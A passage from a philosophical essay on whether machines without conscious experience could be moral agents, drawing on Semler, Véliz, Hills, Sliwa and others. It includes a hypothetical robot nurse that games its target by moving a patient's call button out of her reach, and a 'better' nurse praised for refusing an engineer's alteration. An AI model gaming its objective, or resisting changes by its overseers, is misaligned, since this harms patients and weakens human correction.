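Aleks could have all three capacities and still take the short path. Arpaly describes Mary, who knows that she will break a promise and upset a friend if she doesn't return a book promptly, but doesn't go to the post office because it is freezing outside. She sees the reason to go and feels guilty, but doesn't care enough to act on it. If Aleks injures the bystander because he, too, sees the moral reason but doesn't care enough to act on it, he is a moral agent who has behaved badly.

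Semler argues that an entity with no conscious experience could have all three capacities. A delivery robot on Aleks's route, for example, could learn about the bystander through a camera, from what it knows about the bodily signs of pain, or from someone's warning. Semler thinks sensitivity depends on whether the robot gets the information, not on how it gets it.

Showing that the robot recognises a reason is harder. Many robots choose routes by adding up penalties, and a designer might assign a penalty of 5 to a puddle and 500 to a bystander. This robot would usually take the longer path, but only as it would to avoid a very deep puddle. To recognise the injury as a moral reason, it would also have to take the fact that the bystander would be hurt into account in other decisions. It would warn him, help him if it knocked him down anyway, and see that the same fact counts against sending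 another robot down the path. None of this obviously requires experience, but it requires much more than a high penalty for hitting him.

Semler also argues that a nonconscious agent acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes that helping is morally right and wants to do what is morally right. This is not enough by Arpaly's standard, because the same description fits Ron. But Semler can repair the example by having the agent believe that the stranger will come to harm without help, and want him not to be harmed.

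### Véliz on moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that anything without feelings could want this in the way that moral agency requires. Her moral zombies give to charity and betray people just as human beings do, but feel nothing while doing it. Her argument is about sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and not about experience in general. It has roughly these steps:

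1. A moral agent must be accountable, and only an agent that governs itself and responds to reasons can be accountable.
2. To respond to a consideration as a reason, an agent must care about it.
3. An agent can care about something only if it can feel the pull of it.
4. Moral zombies feel nothing, so they care about nothing. Their "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by a number.
5. They therefore can't respond to moral reasons. They can't govern themselves either, because they can't endorse their goals as their own.
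6. So moral zombies are not moral agents, however well they behave.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She says the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. In another example, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. She argues separately that understanding harm requires some experience of pleasure and pain.

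Much of what Véliz says about algorithms is true but doesn't support the third step. A self-driving car can't decide to spend the day in the countryside. A program that finds customers for poor-value private colleges, by looking for people in poor districts who have clicked on payday loan advertisements, can't wonder whether it is preying on them. But the program has no information about the harm and couldn't use that information if it had it. Even if engineers could make the program feel pain, it would go on finding the same customers. Véliz answers that greater intelligence wouldn't help, since a very clever chess program might still have no wish to give up chess for philanthropy. She is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee a moral motive, but a program may lack that motive for some reason other than a lack of feeling.

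The zombie on the woman's foot is a better test. It moves when she says it is hurting her, but it would stay put if she explained that she was joking or if its weight was stopping her from bleeding to death. This is the sort of pattern that Fischer and Ravizza look for, so Véliz has to show that it counts as responding to a reason only if the agent feels something.

Semler replies that Véliz treats what usually happens in humans as if it were necessary. People often feel drawn towards the right action, and this helps them act quickly and well. But they can also follow their reasoning when they feel nothing, or when they feel pulled equally in two directions. Sometimes they have to act against a strong feeling, especially when their own interests are involved. Semler also cites Ronald Arkin's claim that robotic weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration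 would not affect their decisions. Semler thinks that if we found out that no feelings had influenced a person's long series of apparently sensible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

Arkin's point gives Semler little help. Optical illusions mislead us too, but that doesn't show we could see without eyes. The person who decides without feeling is a better example, though she presumably has feelings at other times. Véliz could say that those feelings taught her what to care about, as a doctor who calmly sets a broken arm may have learned to care about pain by suffering it. But this explains how the doctor came to care, and leaves open whether someone could come to care in another way.

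Véliz's claim about endorsement faces a similar problem. A smoker trying to quit may find that all his feelings favour a cigarette. He can still endorse the goal of quitting, because he judges that his health is worth more. If judgment can be enough for him to endorse a goal, Véliz needs to explain why it could not be enough for the zombie.

### Whether a desire for someone's good amounts to caring

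Véliz calls her view Humean, because David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move us to act morally and that we also need passions. Hume's claim supports her view only if passions must be felt. Semler relies on a Humean account of desire that doesn't require this. Hume himself wrote of calm passions that we know more by their effects than by any immediate feeling.

Semler adds that most philosophers reject the view that people do everything for their own pleasure, which would make moral motivation depend on feelings. People sometimes help others because it is right, or for the others' sake, regardless of how it affects their own state of mind. A nonconscious agent could also want other people to do well. Semler suggests that it might have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying desires about itself.

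But a functional desire for a good result does not always amount to caring. Suppose a hospital builds a robot nurse to reduce patients' calls. A frightened woman keeps pressing her call button, and the robot moves it out of her reach. This satisfies the robot's desire for fewer calls, but the robot had no desire for her to be well. Véliz describes the same kind of failure in a program that uses not making people cry as a proxy for not making them suffer, and so would be wrong about vaccinating children.

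A better robot nurse would want the patient herself to be well. It would notice when she was too proud to ring, find out what was frightening her, and put off other work to stay with her. If talking made her worse, it would try something else. It would not consider its job done just because she had stopped complaining. If an engineer offered to alter it so that silence would satisfy it, it would refuse, because then nobody would be looking after the patient.

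We can reasonably say that this second robot cares about the patient, in the sense that matters for acting for a moral reason. The woman at the harbour acts for the girl's sake because she is trying to keep the girl alive, and this would be true even if she were too busy swimming to feel anything. In a passage quoted in *From duty for the right reasons*, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later proposed that a right action deserves praise to the extent that it manifests "an intrinsic desire" for the right or the good, meaning a desire for it for its own sake. If desires need not be felt, the second robot could have such a desire.

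The patient might still be disappointed to learn that the robot had never felt anything for her. We want our friends to be troubled by our troubles and to help. Nahmias and colleagues would also object that nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing. But something can matter to an agent because it guides what the agent does, or because the agent's own life goes better or worse depending on it. The patient's recovery could matter to the robot in the first way alone. Acting for a moral reason often requires no more than this, since the girl's drowning is a reason to act because it is bad for her, whether or not it is bad for anyone on the wall. If nothing could be good or bad for the robot, though, it could make no sacrifices, and praising it for courage or self-denial would be a mistake.

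### Judgment, rules and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons that would also apply to many other machines. One is that nobody can codify moral judgment, meaning that no list of rules, however long, would let someone without it work out the right action in every situation. Even people who accept a general moral theory need judgment to apply it. A Kantian has to decide how to describe what she intends to do before she can test it, and someone who recognises several basic duties has to decide which is most pressing. If machines can only follow the rules that programmers write for them, they can't make moral judgments.

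This is a good objection to the lookup table and to any robot that works like the attendant's rule book. But as Semler points out, it concerns how people program machines, and a nonconscious agent need not work from a moral rule book. Engineers already build systems that learn from examples instead of rules written for each case. These systems still run on code, but brain cells also obey physical laws, and we don't infer from this that a judge's verdicts follow from a list of moral principles. Purves and colleagues need to show that nothing running on code could learn to judge cases as people do, and our inability to write the rules down doesn't show this.

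Having experiences wouldn't free an agent from its rules either. Suppose the attendant feels wretched about leaving a girl without a permit in the water but can't see that her case calls for an exception. His feelings don't give him the judgment he lacks, which a machine without feelings might have if it had learned to recognise exceptions.

The other objection is that even a weapon that never made a mistake would not act for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues consider two accounts of taking something as a reason. According to T. M. Scanlon, this mainly means having a belief-like attitude that the consideration counts in favour of an action. According to Mark Schroeder, it means that the consideration strikes the agent as salient when she thinks about the action. Purves and colleagues deny that an AI system can take something as a reason in either sense. They compare autonomous weapons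 to two soldiers, one a sociopath and the other a racist who is glad of the chance to kill people he hates. Even if both soldiers killed only legitimate targets, we would be uneasy about sending them to war. Purves and colleagues think there is a similar reason against sending machines, though it could be outweighed if the machines behaved much better than human soldiers.

The example of the soldiers shows that we care about why someone kills as well as whom he kills. It does not show that a machine without experience lacks reasons, because both soldiers have experiences, and the racist's fault lies in his feelings. The weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind could do only a narrow range of tasks and could not hold a conversation, so they plausibly would have no attitudes about reasons. It is less obvious that the second robot nurse would have none. The patient's fear is salient to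 the nurse at least in the sense that it keeps affecting what the nurse considers and does. The claim that salience must also be felt needs a separate argument, and Semler observes that Purves and colleagues suggest such a requirement without explaining it.

### Whether the agent must be aware of the reason

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks put on his shoes and jacket and drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death, then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. According to King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, he seemed to notice only then that his own hands were badly cut. Parks and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, recordings of his sleep showed abnormalities, and he had got on very well with his in-laws. The jury accepted that he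 had been sleepwalking and acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

Parks followed the streets to the house, so he was responding to his surroundings. Levy thinks sleepwalkers carry out what he calls action scripts, routines in which each movement triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. A script responds only to the cues that belong to it, so his mother-in-law's begging could not stop him. Levy argues that Parks's behaviour was at most weakly responsive to reasons, meaning that it would have changed in some possible situation but not in the regular pattern that guidance control requires. Scripts explain the drive better than the stabbing, which Parks had presumably never practised.

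Levy uses the case to support what he calls the consciousness thesis, his claim that responsibility requires being conscious of the morally significant facts. The relevant facts are those the agent believes to hold, so a thief who thinks he is stealing from a poor widow can be blameworthy even if she is rich and had thrown the bag away. Levy uses "conscious" to mean that the agent can easily call the information to mind for use in reasoning, and that it is already guiding the agent's behaviour.

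Under the thesis, some people who are awake are not directly responsible for what they do. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. Participants preferred the man in both versions, and rated whichever quality he had as more important for the job. Caruso reports that Levy thinks participants were not directly responsible for the sexism of their decision if they would have rejected the choice had they recognised it as sexist. They could not check the bias against their values because they were aware only of the reason they had made up to justify their choice.

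Levy's thesis concerns something close to access consciousness, not experience, and he says that zombies "lack nothing in the way of awareness". If a zombie drove to the same house awake, knew whom it was stabbing and understood her when she begged it to stop, it would meet Levy's condition. The sleeping Parks would not, even if he had been having vivid experiences throughout. The thesis therefore does not exclude zombies from responsibility, but it doesn't show that they are responsible either, because Levy offers only a necessary condition. He also holds, for reasons to do with luck, that nobody is ever responsible for anything.

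King and Carruthers deny that responsibility requires even this kind of awareness. They treat felt experience as irrelevant, because someone who says "I didn't see you there" is appealing to a lack of information rather than of feeling. They agree that Parks was not responsible, but explain why differently. Studies of sleepwalkers have found activity in pathways that control movement, while most of the areas that support decisions and evaluation are shut down. On their account, Parks's actions therefore bypassed his values, whereas ordinary unconscious processes need not.

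King and Carruthers give the example of a person at a party who is absorbed in one conversation and hears her name in another. Her brain must have monitored the other conversation and judged it relevant before she became aware of it. They apply this to a case of Levy's, in which a woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends, but puts on the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Levy thinks that her knowledge of the date guides her choice of necklace but is not available enough to make her responsible for forgetting. King and Carruthers suggest that the date may have activated the memory, but that she did not become aware of it because she judged it less important than her plans. If so, her forgetting reflects her priorities, and her husband may have good reason to blame her.

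They grant that the memory losing one competition for her attention does not prove that she cares too little about her marriage, and that serious trouble at work might partly excuse her. Levy can reply that the memory competed with whatever she was doing at the time, whereas conscious thought would have let her compare it with everything she values. A reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that an unconscious attitude might still be her own if she would have noticed and changed it had she cared enough. On that view, being able to bring a reason to mind may sometimes be enough, even if she never does.

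Arpaly goes further, because she thinks people can act for moral reasons without knowing it. Huck Finn thinks he ought to turn Jim in, but on the raft he learns that Jim shares his language, his ignorance and his superstitions, and he begins to treat him as a friend and even apologises to him. When Huck gets the chance to turn Jim in, he can't do it, and Arpaly thinks this is largely because he has come to see Jim as a person. Jim's personhood is what makes helping him right, so Huck deserves praise. If Huck had merely been too squeamish to see a man in chains, as Jonathan Bennett interprets him, he would have done the right thing by luck.

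Sliwa (2016) sets a higher standard in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*. She argues that an action has moral worth only if it is motivated both by a concern to do what is right and by the knowledge that it is right. A robot that rescued the girl because she was drowning could meet Arpaly's standard without any view about right and wrong, but it would also need moral knowledge to meet Sliwa's.

Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, agrees with Levy that blame requires awareness of a reason, but thinks Levy misdescribes the requirement. In his version of Levy's example, the thief, Zac, takes the bag out of an unconscious desire to impress his dead father. Zac's belief that the widow is poor makes him hesitate, but he takes the bag anyway. Since the belief doesn't guide what he does, Levy's thesis implies that he isn't blameworthy, though he clearly seems to be.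 Hatcher proposes that people can be blameworthy only for a response to a reason they are conscious of, and he counts acting in spite of a reason as a response to it. In his sense, a person is conscious of a reason when it is available to them at that moment for slow, deliberate reasoning.

Hatcher's argument begins with a minimal kind of control, in which an agent represents a reason and acts because of it or in spite of it. Blame requires at least this much. But chimpanzees have it too, as when they detect a rival's motives and attack him, and Hatcher assumes that only persons can be blameworthy. He therefore argues that blame requires a kind of control that only persons have, which differs from a chimpanzee's in how persons represent their reasons. Because persons are rational beings, the representation must make the reason available to their reasoning. Parks represented the road but could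 not reason about anything, so he was not to blame. Hatcher's verdict would stand even if unconscious processes can integrate information, as some researchers argue against Levy.

The step from the kind of control to the way of representing reasons is the weakest. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that persons differ from chimpanzees in which reasons they can represent, because animals lack the concepts that moral reasons involve. Hatcher answers that some of these concepts, such as pain and cause, are simple enough for chimpanzees, while others are so complex that many people lack them. He thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that the correct moral theory uses only concepts that nearly all people have and no animals do. But the assumption is less arbitrary than he suggests, because children learn what a promise is without studying any theory, and there is little sign that chimpanzees learn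 it.

Hatcher also disagrees with Arpaly about Huck. Huck notices that he would feel bad if he gave Jim up, and he reasons with that feeling, so Hatcher thinks Huck is conscious of what moves him even though he can't put it into words. Although Huck's case involves a feeling, Hatcher takes no position on how consciousness in his sense relates to experience. A zombie that deliberated about whether to take the widow's bag would be conscious of its reasons in this sense. It would also be a person, because Hatcher holds that having rational capacities makes something a person.

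## Moral concepts and moral understanding

An agent needs some grasp of wrongness, or at least the ability to acquire it, before we can fairly hold it to a moral standard. The harbour attendant who would leave a girl in the water because she had no mooring permit can reason well enough about permits, but he doesn't grasp why letting her drown would be wrong. Most people would still blame him, because a grown man could have worked that out. A toddler who drops a kitten into a pond may also do it on purpose, but toddlers, as Semler points out, lack moral concepts, and we don't hold them to moral standards as we do the attendant. Some critics of nonconscious moral agency think only feelings can give an agent a grasp of wrongness.

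### Having the concept of wrongness

On Semler's account, a moral agent needs some sense of which matters are moral, and it needs concepts such as wrongness, pain and equality. It doesn't need a correct moral theory, since few people have one. Having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than repeating verdicts one has heard. Suppose a robot nurse has learned from examples that it is wrong to read a patient's letters or listen at her door. If it has the concept of wrongness, it should see that searching her phone would also be wrong, although none of the examples mentioned phones. It should also see that reading a letter aloud to her would be fine if she had lost her glasses.

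Having a concept may also require being able to combine it freely with one's other concepts, which the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. An agent that can think that a nurse has wronged a patient should also be able to think that a patient has wronged a nurse. A program that could apply "wronged" only to patients would probably have learned a pattern in hospital complaints rather than the meaning of the word.

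Semler adds that an agent with moral concepts should be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones. A hospital may require its nurses to wear blue and forbid them to take patients' money. If the manager dropped both rules, a nurse could wear green without doing anything wrong, but taking patients' money would still be wrong. An agent that saw both rules only as management requirements would not have the concept of moral wrongness, even if it never broke either of them.

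None of these tests mentions experience. Many concepts that matter to morality, such as equality, have no obvious connection with any particular feeling. Others are connected with feelings but don't depend on them. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough, and someone whose friends have never broken a promise can know what a promise is.

Pain is a harder case, because how pain feels seems to be most of what pain is. Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which a person has through feeling it, from a third-personal concept, which we use to think about other people's pain. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad, without knowing how pain feels. Semler thinks the robot could still know what it owed to people in pain, and she observes that nobody has a complete grasp of any concept.

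### Rodogno's comparison with colour

Raffaele Rodogno argues in a chapter of *Social Robots* (2016) that we can master the concept "morally wrong" only through moral emotions. He is a neo-sentimentalist, which means roughly that he explains moral concepts in terms of the emotions that actions merit. On this view, calling an action wrong means something like "guilt or indignation about this would be warranted".

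Rodogno compares wrongness with redness. He imagines a blind person with an instrument that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can sort tomatoes from limes and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But he thinks she can't grasp why certain colours make people feel calm or tired, because these connections depend on how the colours look. Similarly, someone who had never felt guilt or indignation might sort actions correctly into right and wrong, but would miss part of what "wrong" means.

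Semler replies first that this sets the standard too high, since a person can miss some inferences involving a concept and still have it. She cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether Mary learns anything new when she first sees something red but, according to Semler, they assume she had the concept of red before that.

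Mary's story makes it hard to claim that the blind woman has no concept of red. But some philosophers think that Mary gains a second concept of red when she leaves the room, one based on how red looks. Rodogno could say that moral agents need a second concept of wrongness, based on how guilt and indignation feel, but Mary's story doesn't show whether they do.

Semler also replies that the blind woman can make the inferences that Rodogno thinks she cannot make. She can find out that blue calms people and study what happens in their brains when it does. She might even guess that red goes with anger, because blood and fire are red. An agent without emotions could likewise reason its way to conclusions about what is wrong.

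This is Semler's best reply, and it works better for wrongness than for colour. Nothing about a tomato makes it deserve to look red, so a blind person has to rely on what sighted people tell her. But there are reasons why an action deserves indignation. A nurse who reads a patient's letters has betrayed her trust, and an agent could recognise the betrayal without feeling indignant. It could also notice when indignation was misplaced, such as outrage at a nurse's tattoo. An agent that had only learned to predict what makes people indignant could not recognise that their indignation was misplaced.

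Rodogno might answer that we can't judge whether indignation is warranted unless we are able to feel it. Rationalists in ethics would deny this. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* describes their view that anyone who understands what it means to torture an innocent person for fun can know that it is wrong, without any experience of torture. This doesn't refute Rodogno, because he thinks emotions are needed to understand the word "wrong". But he then has to say what mistakes an agent without emotions would make, or what it would fail to see, when it used the word.

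Semler's remaining reply is that we shouldn't assume such an agent would misuse the word "wrong". She says it may be an open question whether engineers could build a system without experience that used the word correctly, and that a zombie would use it exactly as we do. She is right that the question is open. The zombie example adds little, because Rodogno can grant that a zombie would say "wrong" whenever we do but deny that it would mean what we mean.

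### Explaining a broken promise

An agent might apply the concept of wrongness correctly without understanding why anything is wrong. Semler suggests a moral version of John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. In Searle's version, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for manipulating the symbols. In the moral version, he would look up the right verdict on every action and act on it, without knowing why it was right.

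Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), lists six abilities that the man would need in order to understand why something is wrong. Take the robot nurse that promised to ring a patient's daughter and finished its round early instead. It acted wrongly because it had promised, and the patient was relying on it. If it understands this, it can do the following:

1. It can follow the explanation when the patient gives it.
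2. It can give the explanation in its own words.
3. Given that it has promised and that she is relying on it, it can conclude that it would be wrong not to ring.
4. It can reach the right conclusion about a similar case. If it told another patient "leave it with me" and he is now waiting for news, it can see that it would be wrong to forget him, although it never said "I promise".
5. Told only that it was wrong not to ring, it can give the promise as the reason, and not the fact that the patient complained.
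6. Told that a colleague wronged someone by keeping a promise too late for it to be any use, it can explain what was wrong with that.

Hills thinks all six abilities are necessary for moral understanding and suspects that together they are sufficient. Semler points out that none of them requires experience, since they are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts in new situations. The man in the room could not exercise the fourth and sixth abilities in a case his instructions didn't cover.

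The list also explains why a person who takes someone's word for a moral claim may not understand it well. In one of Hills's examples, Eleanor believes a friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Hills thinks that Eleanor now knows why it is wrong but doesn't understand why, because she couldn't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses one explanation of people's unease about moral testimony, which is that we should use our own moral understanding instead. A robot that had learned all its morality from its makers' statements might be in Eleanor's position. To work out whether eating fish is wrong, Eleanor needs to know more about farming and to think about what makes it cruel. She already has feelings, and more of them wouldn't help her with this.

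### Knowing right from wrong without being able to explain it

Hills's list may demand too much of people who understand morality well but can't put it into words. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing because she responds to the features of a situation that make it right. When asked to explain, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. She isn't good at abstract cases either. Julie would do badly on Hills's list, but Sliwa thinks she has deep moral understanding. A friend who is dreading a family reunion with a quarrelsome relative can still learn from her what he should do, because she asks about the things that matter.

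Sliwa therefore identifies moral understanding with the ability to acquire moral knowledge. To understand why a particular action is wrong is just to know enough about why it is wrong. Eleanor's friend understands more than Eleanor does because she knows more about how farmers keep and slaughter animals. People don't have to draw the conclusion themselves. In another of Sliwa's examples, Samir can't decide whether to tell a friend that he has a bad feeling about the friend's new boyfriend. He sees the reasons for and against it but can't weigh them, so he asks someone whose judgment he trusts. Sliwa thinks he then understands why he should tell the truth, although someone else weighed the reasons for him.

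Sliwa's account gives experience a larger role than Hills's does. She quotes George Orwell's description of walking behind a prisoner to the gallows in Burma. The man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell saw "the unspeakable wrongness, of cutting a life short when it is in full tide". He didn't reason his way to this conclusion. Sliwa thinks that watching the man helped him understand why capital punishment is wrong, and may also have made him better at understanding such things. Similarly, a woman who has worked in a hostile office may notice harassment that others miss.

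Orwell's case is awkward for Semler. Orwell knew before he set out that the guards were going to kill a healthy man, so it is hard to say what fact he learned from the puddle. Semler could answer that Orwell had never put the facts together. When the prisoner stepped around the puddle, Orwell saw that he was still making plans, if only for the next few seconds, and that the hanging would end all of them. An agent without feelings could make that connection too. But a critic may doubt that such an agent would have paid any attention to the puddle, and the shock may have made Orwell see its importance.

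Sliwa allows that people can also gain moral understanding through testimony and reasoning. Semler uses this to argue that an agent without experience would lack one route to understanding but could take others. She concedes that such an agent might have a less rich grasp of what makes actions wrong than we do. According to Dishaw (2024), Hills and Sliwa share the view that moral understanding is understanding why something is so. If that view is right, feelings could be a very good way to find out why something is wrong without being part of understanding it.

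One could argue that feelings are sometimes a form of moral understanding, not just a way of getting it. According to *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, Sliwa's account counts a gut feeling of wrongness as an instance of moral understanding. But people have had equally strong gut feelings against interracial marriage. Gut feelings can amount to understanding only if they respond to what makes an action wrong, as Julie's do. A state that nobody feels might respond to the same things.

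Preston Werner's argument about moral perception, which Shepherd and Levy discuss, raises the same issue. In his example, Norma and Pathos see some young people pour petrol on a cat and burn it. Norma is horrified, but Pathos, who has an empathic dysfunction, lacks her strong emotional response. Werner thinks that Norma's experience represents what is happening as bad and that Pathos's doesn't. Shepherd and Levy take seriously the worry that Norma perceives the badness because of what her state represents, or because it is reliably connected with events like this one, and not because of how it feels. If so, a robot could have a state that represented cruelty as bad and made it drop everything else to rescue the cat. It would then perceive the badness that Pathos misses, without feeling Norma's horror.

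People may learn something from being wronged that they can't learn from watching it happen to others. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, argues that victims gain a distinctive understanding of what it is like to endure the emotional pain of having to make sense of their lives and themselves as people who have been wronged. By reflecting on this, they can reach an understanding that applies beyond their own case. This is plausible, since a man who discovers that his wife has deceived him for ten years has to reinterpret those years. A robot with no conscious experience could not learn about deceit in this way. But a woman whom nobody has ever seriously deceived has not learned about it this way either, and she is still to blame if she deceives her husband. So this kind of understanding, though valuable, can't be a condition of being a moral agent.

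### Empathy, psychopathy and autism

Perhaps a moral agent must at least be capable of empathy. Philosophers distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person feels, from affective empathy, which involves sharing some of that feeling. A swindler who can tell when a widow is lonely enough to trust him has cognitive empathy. An agent without experience could have only cognitive empathy, so some philosophers have looked for people who seem to have one kind without the other.

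Semler reports that philosophers disagree about whether moral agency requires empathy. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that it does not, because autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate about moral questions and make moral judgments. Elisa Aaltola argued in 2014 that it requires affective empathy. On her account, psychopaths have a lot of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse, which suggests that affective empathy is the kind that matters. Paul Litton pointed out in 2008 that psychopaths also have many difficulties in governing themselves rationally, which might impair their responsiveness to reasons regardless of what they feel for other people.

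Litton's point weakens Aaltola's argument. If a man abandons his own plans as readily as he breaks his promises to others, his lack of sympathy can't fully explain his behavior. Semler adds that psychopaths might be moral agents who understand what is wrong and do it anyway, though whether they are to blame is a separate question.

The clinical evidence is too uncertain to support much philosophy. Kennett says that autistic people lack empathy, while Aaltola says that they have a good deal of affective empathy. Autistic people vary widely, and many find other people's distress overwhelming. The old generalisation that they lack empathy fails to distinguish being unable to read a stranger's face from not caring how he feels.

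Psychopathy is also a mixture of traits, including callousness and impulsiveness, which do not always go together. Experiments on how well psychopaths grasp morality have produced conflicting results. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral from conventional rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a version of the task and told them how many of the actions were moral violations. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did.

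Even clear evidence about affective empathy would not settle whether moral agents need conscious experience. Psychopaths feel anger, boredom and enjoyment, so if they turned out to understand morality perfectly, that would show only that a moral agent doesn't have to feel other people's distress, not that it doesn't have to feel anything.

### Whether an agent must have felt some pleasure or pain

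Véliz makes the more modest claim that a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. She doesn't think we need to have felt every kind of pain to understand it. Someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. A person who gives money to relieve extreme poverty may never have been poor, but she has suffered in other ways and can use this to imagine what poverty must be like. An agent that had never felt anything would have no such experience to draw on.

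Semler doubts that people understand one another by extrapolating from their own feelings. In one of her examples, Mel concludes from having been sad at times that she understands what depression is like, and a person with depression could reasonably object. In another, we know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler also argues that if nobody could understand the significance of an experience without having had it, a man could too easily excuse himself for failing to understand what women go through at work. She quotes Lidal Dror's view that it matters more that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, than exactly how it felt.

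These examples show that having had a similar experience is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral understanding, but not that an agent could understand suffering without ever having had any experience. Mel's sadness may be a poor guide to depression, but when her friend says that getting out of bed feels impossible, Mel draws on her own experience of effort and low spirits to understand her. We can't imagine an octopus's pain, but we believe that there is something it is like for the octopus, and we may have got that idea from our own case. Everyone in Semler's examples has experiences, including us when we think about the octopus. She recognises this and accepts that her claim is somewhat speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

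The closest real cases are people born unable to feel physical pain. They have to learn from others that a burn hurts, but nobody thinks this makes it acceptable for them to burn someone. These cases are only a partial test, because people with the condition can still feel frightened, lonely or ashamed.

Semler asks defenders of the claim to explain two things: why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and how having felt a little pain helps someone understand morality in general. They have a reasonable answer to the first. Pain is bad largely because of how it feels, so an agent that has never felt anything has to take other people's word for the most important part of the explanation. Eleanor likewise has to take her friend's word about farming, but she can visit a farm, whereas the agent can't find out for itself what pain is like.

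The claim that moral understanding depends on having felt pain is most plausible for wrongs that consist in making someone suffer. It is less plausible for wrongs such as rigging an election, or reading the letters of someone who will never find out. To understand what is wrong with these, an agent needs to understand fairness and trust, and it is not clear how having felt pain would help.

Even there, an agent may be able to make up for what it lacks. Suppose a patient has to choose between a month of dull aching and an hour of severe pain, and asks the robot nurse for advice. The robot can tell her what people who have been through both say about them, as a doctor who has never had a migraine does when advising patients who have. It would depend on others for this knowledge more than any human does. But it would know that severe pain is among the worst things that can happen to a person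 and that it must not cause such pain without a very good reason. That seems enough for us to hold it to the standard, even if people who have felt pain understand something it doesn't.

Semler supports her view with the example of a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why what it did was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim, but it doesn't know how it feels to be harmed. She says it is unclear why lacking this knowledge should stop us from holding it responsible. But the zombie has Hills's six abilities by stipulation, so the example can't show that they are sufficient for moral understanding. It only confirms that the abilities, described functionally, don't include experience, which was already clear from the list. Véliz considers much the same creature and concludes that it doesn't understand what it means to hurt someone. Each conclusion depends on a view about what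 understanding is and doesn't follow from the description of the zombie alone.

The zombie thought experiment also cannot show that anyone could build a machine with these abilities but without conscious experience. Feelings may help human beings pick out what matters, and a machine without them might need another way to do so.

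## Being blameworthy: guilt, punishment and the point of blame

Suppose the robot nurse that didn't ring a patient's daughter understood why it should have, and could have rung her for that reason. The patient can reasonably say it did wrong. But blaming people usually involves more than finding fault with what they did. We are angry with them, expect them to feel guilty, and sometimes think they should suffer for it. The charge of dilution is strongest here, because a critic can accept everything Semler says about reasons and understanding and still object that something that feels nothing can't deserve this treatment.

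### Resentment and the demand for good will

P. F. Strawson introduced the reactive attitudes in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) by pointing out how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she won't resent it in the same way. On Strawson's account, we demand some good will from one another and feel resentment when someone shows us ill will or indifference. We feel indignation when the victim is someone else, and guilt when we are the ones at fault.

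If the woman learns that the man didn't see her hand, she will stop resenting him, but she will still expect good will from him in future. If she learns that he is severely deluded, she may stop expecting it. She may then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see him as someone to manage or treat. We can pity or fear a person we see this way, but we don't quarrel with him. According to the consciousness requirement, this is the only attitude we should take towards an entity without experience.

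In the story of the hand, the woman feels resentment and the man only has to have shown contempt, so the story doesn't show that the person we resent must be able to feel. Some of Strawson's followers add this requirement because they think we address the wrongdoer when we express resentment. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes Michael McKenna's version of this view, on which blame is like a turn in a conversation. The man's action showed the woman something about what he thought of her. Her resentment is a reply, and he can answer it with an apology or an excuse. McKenna thinks the man can follow such a conversation only if he is capable of emotions like resentment.

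Someone plausibly has to understand resentment to respond to it properly, but it is less clear that he must be able to feel it. The robot nurse could know that the patient is angry because it broke its promise, that she wants it to admit this, and that "I was busy" would be a poor answer. A very forgiving woman who has never resented anyone can see why a neighbour resents her. She presumably could feel resentment, so she isn't a clear counterexample to McKenna's view, but it is hard to say how a capacity she has never used helps her understand her neighbour.

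### Sparrow on punishing machines

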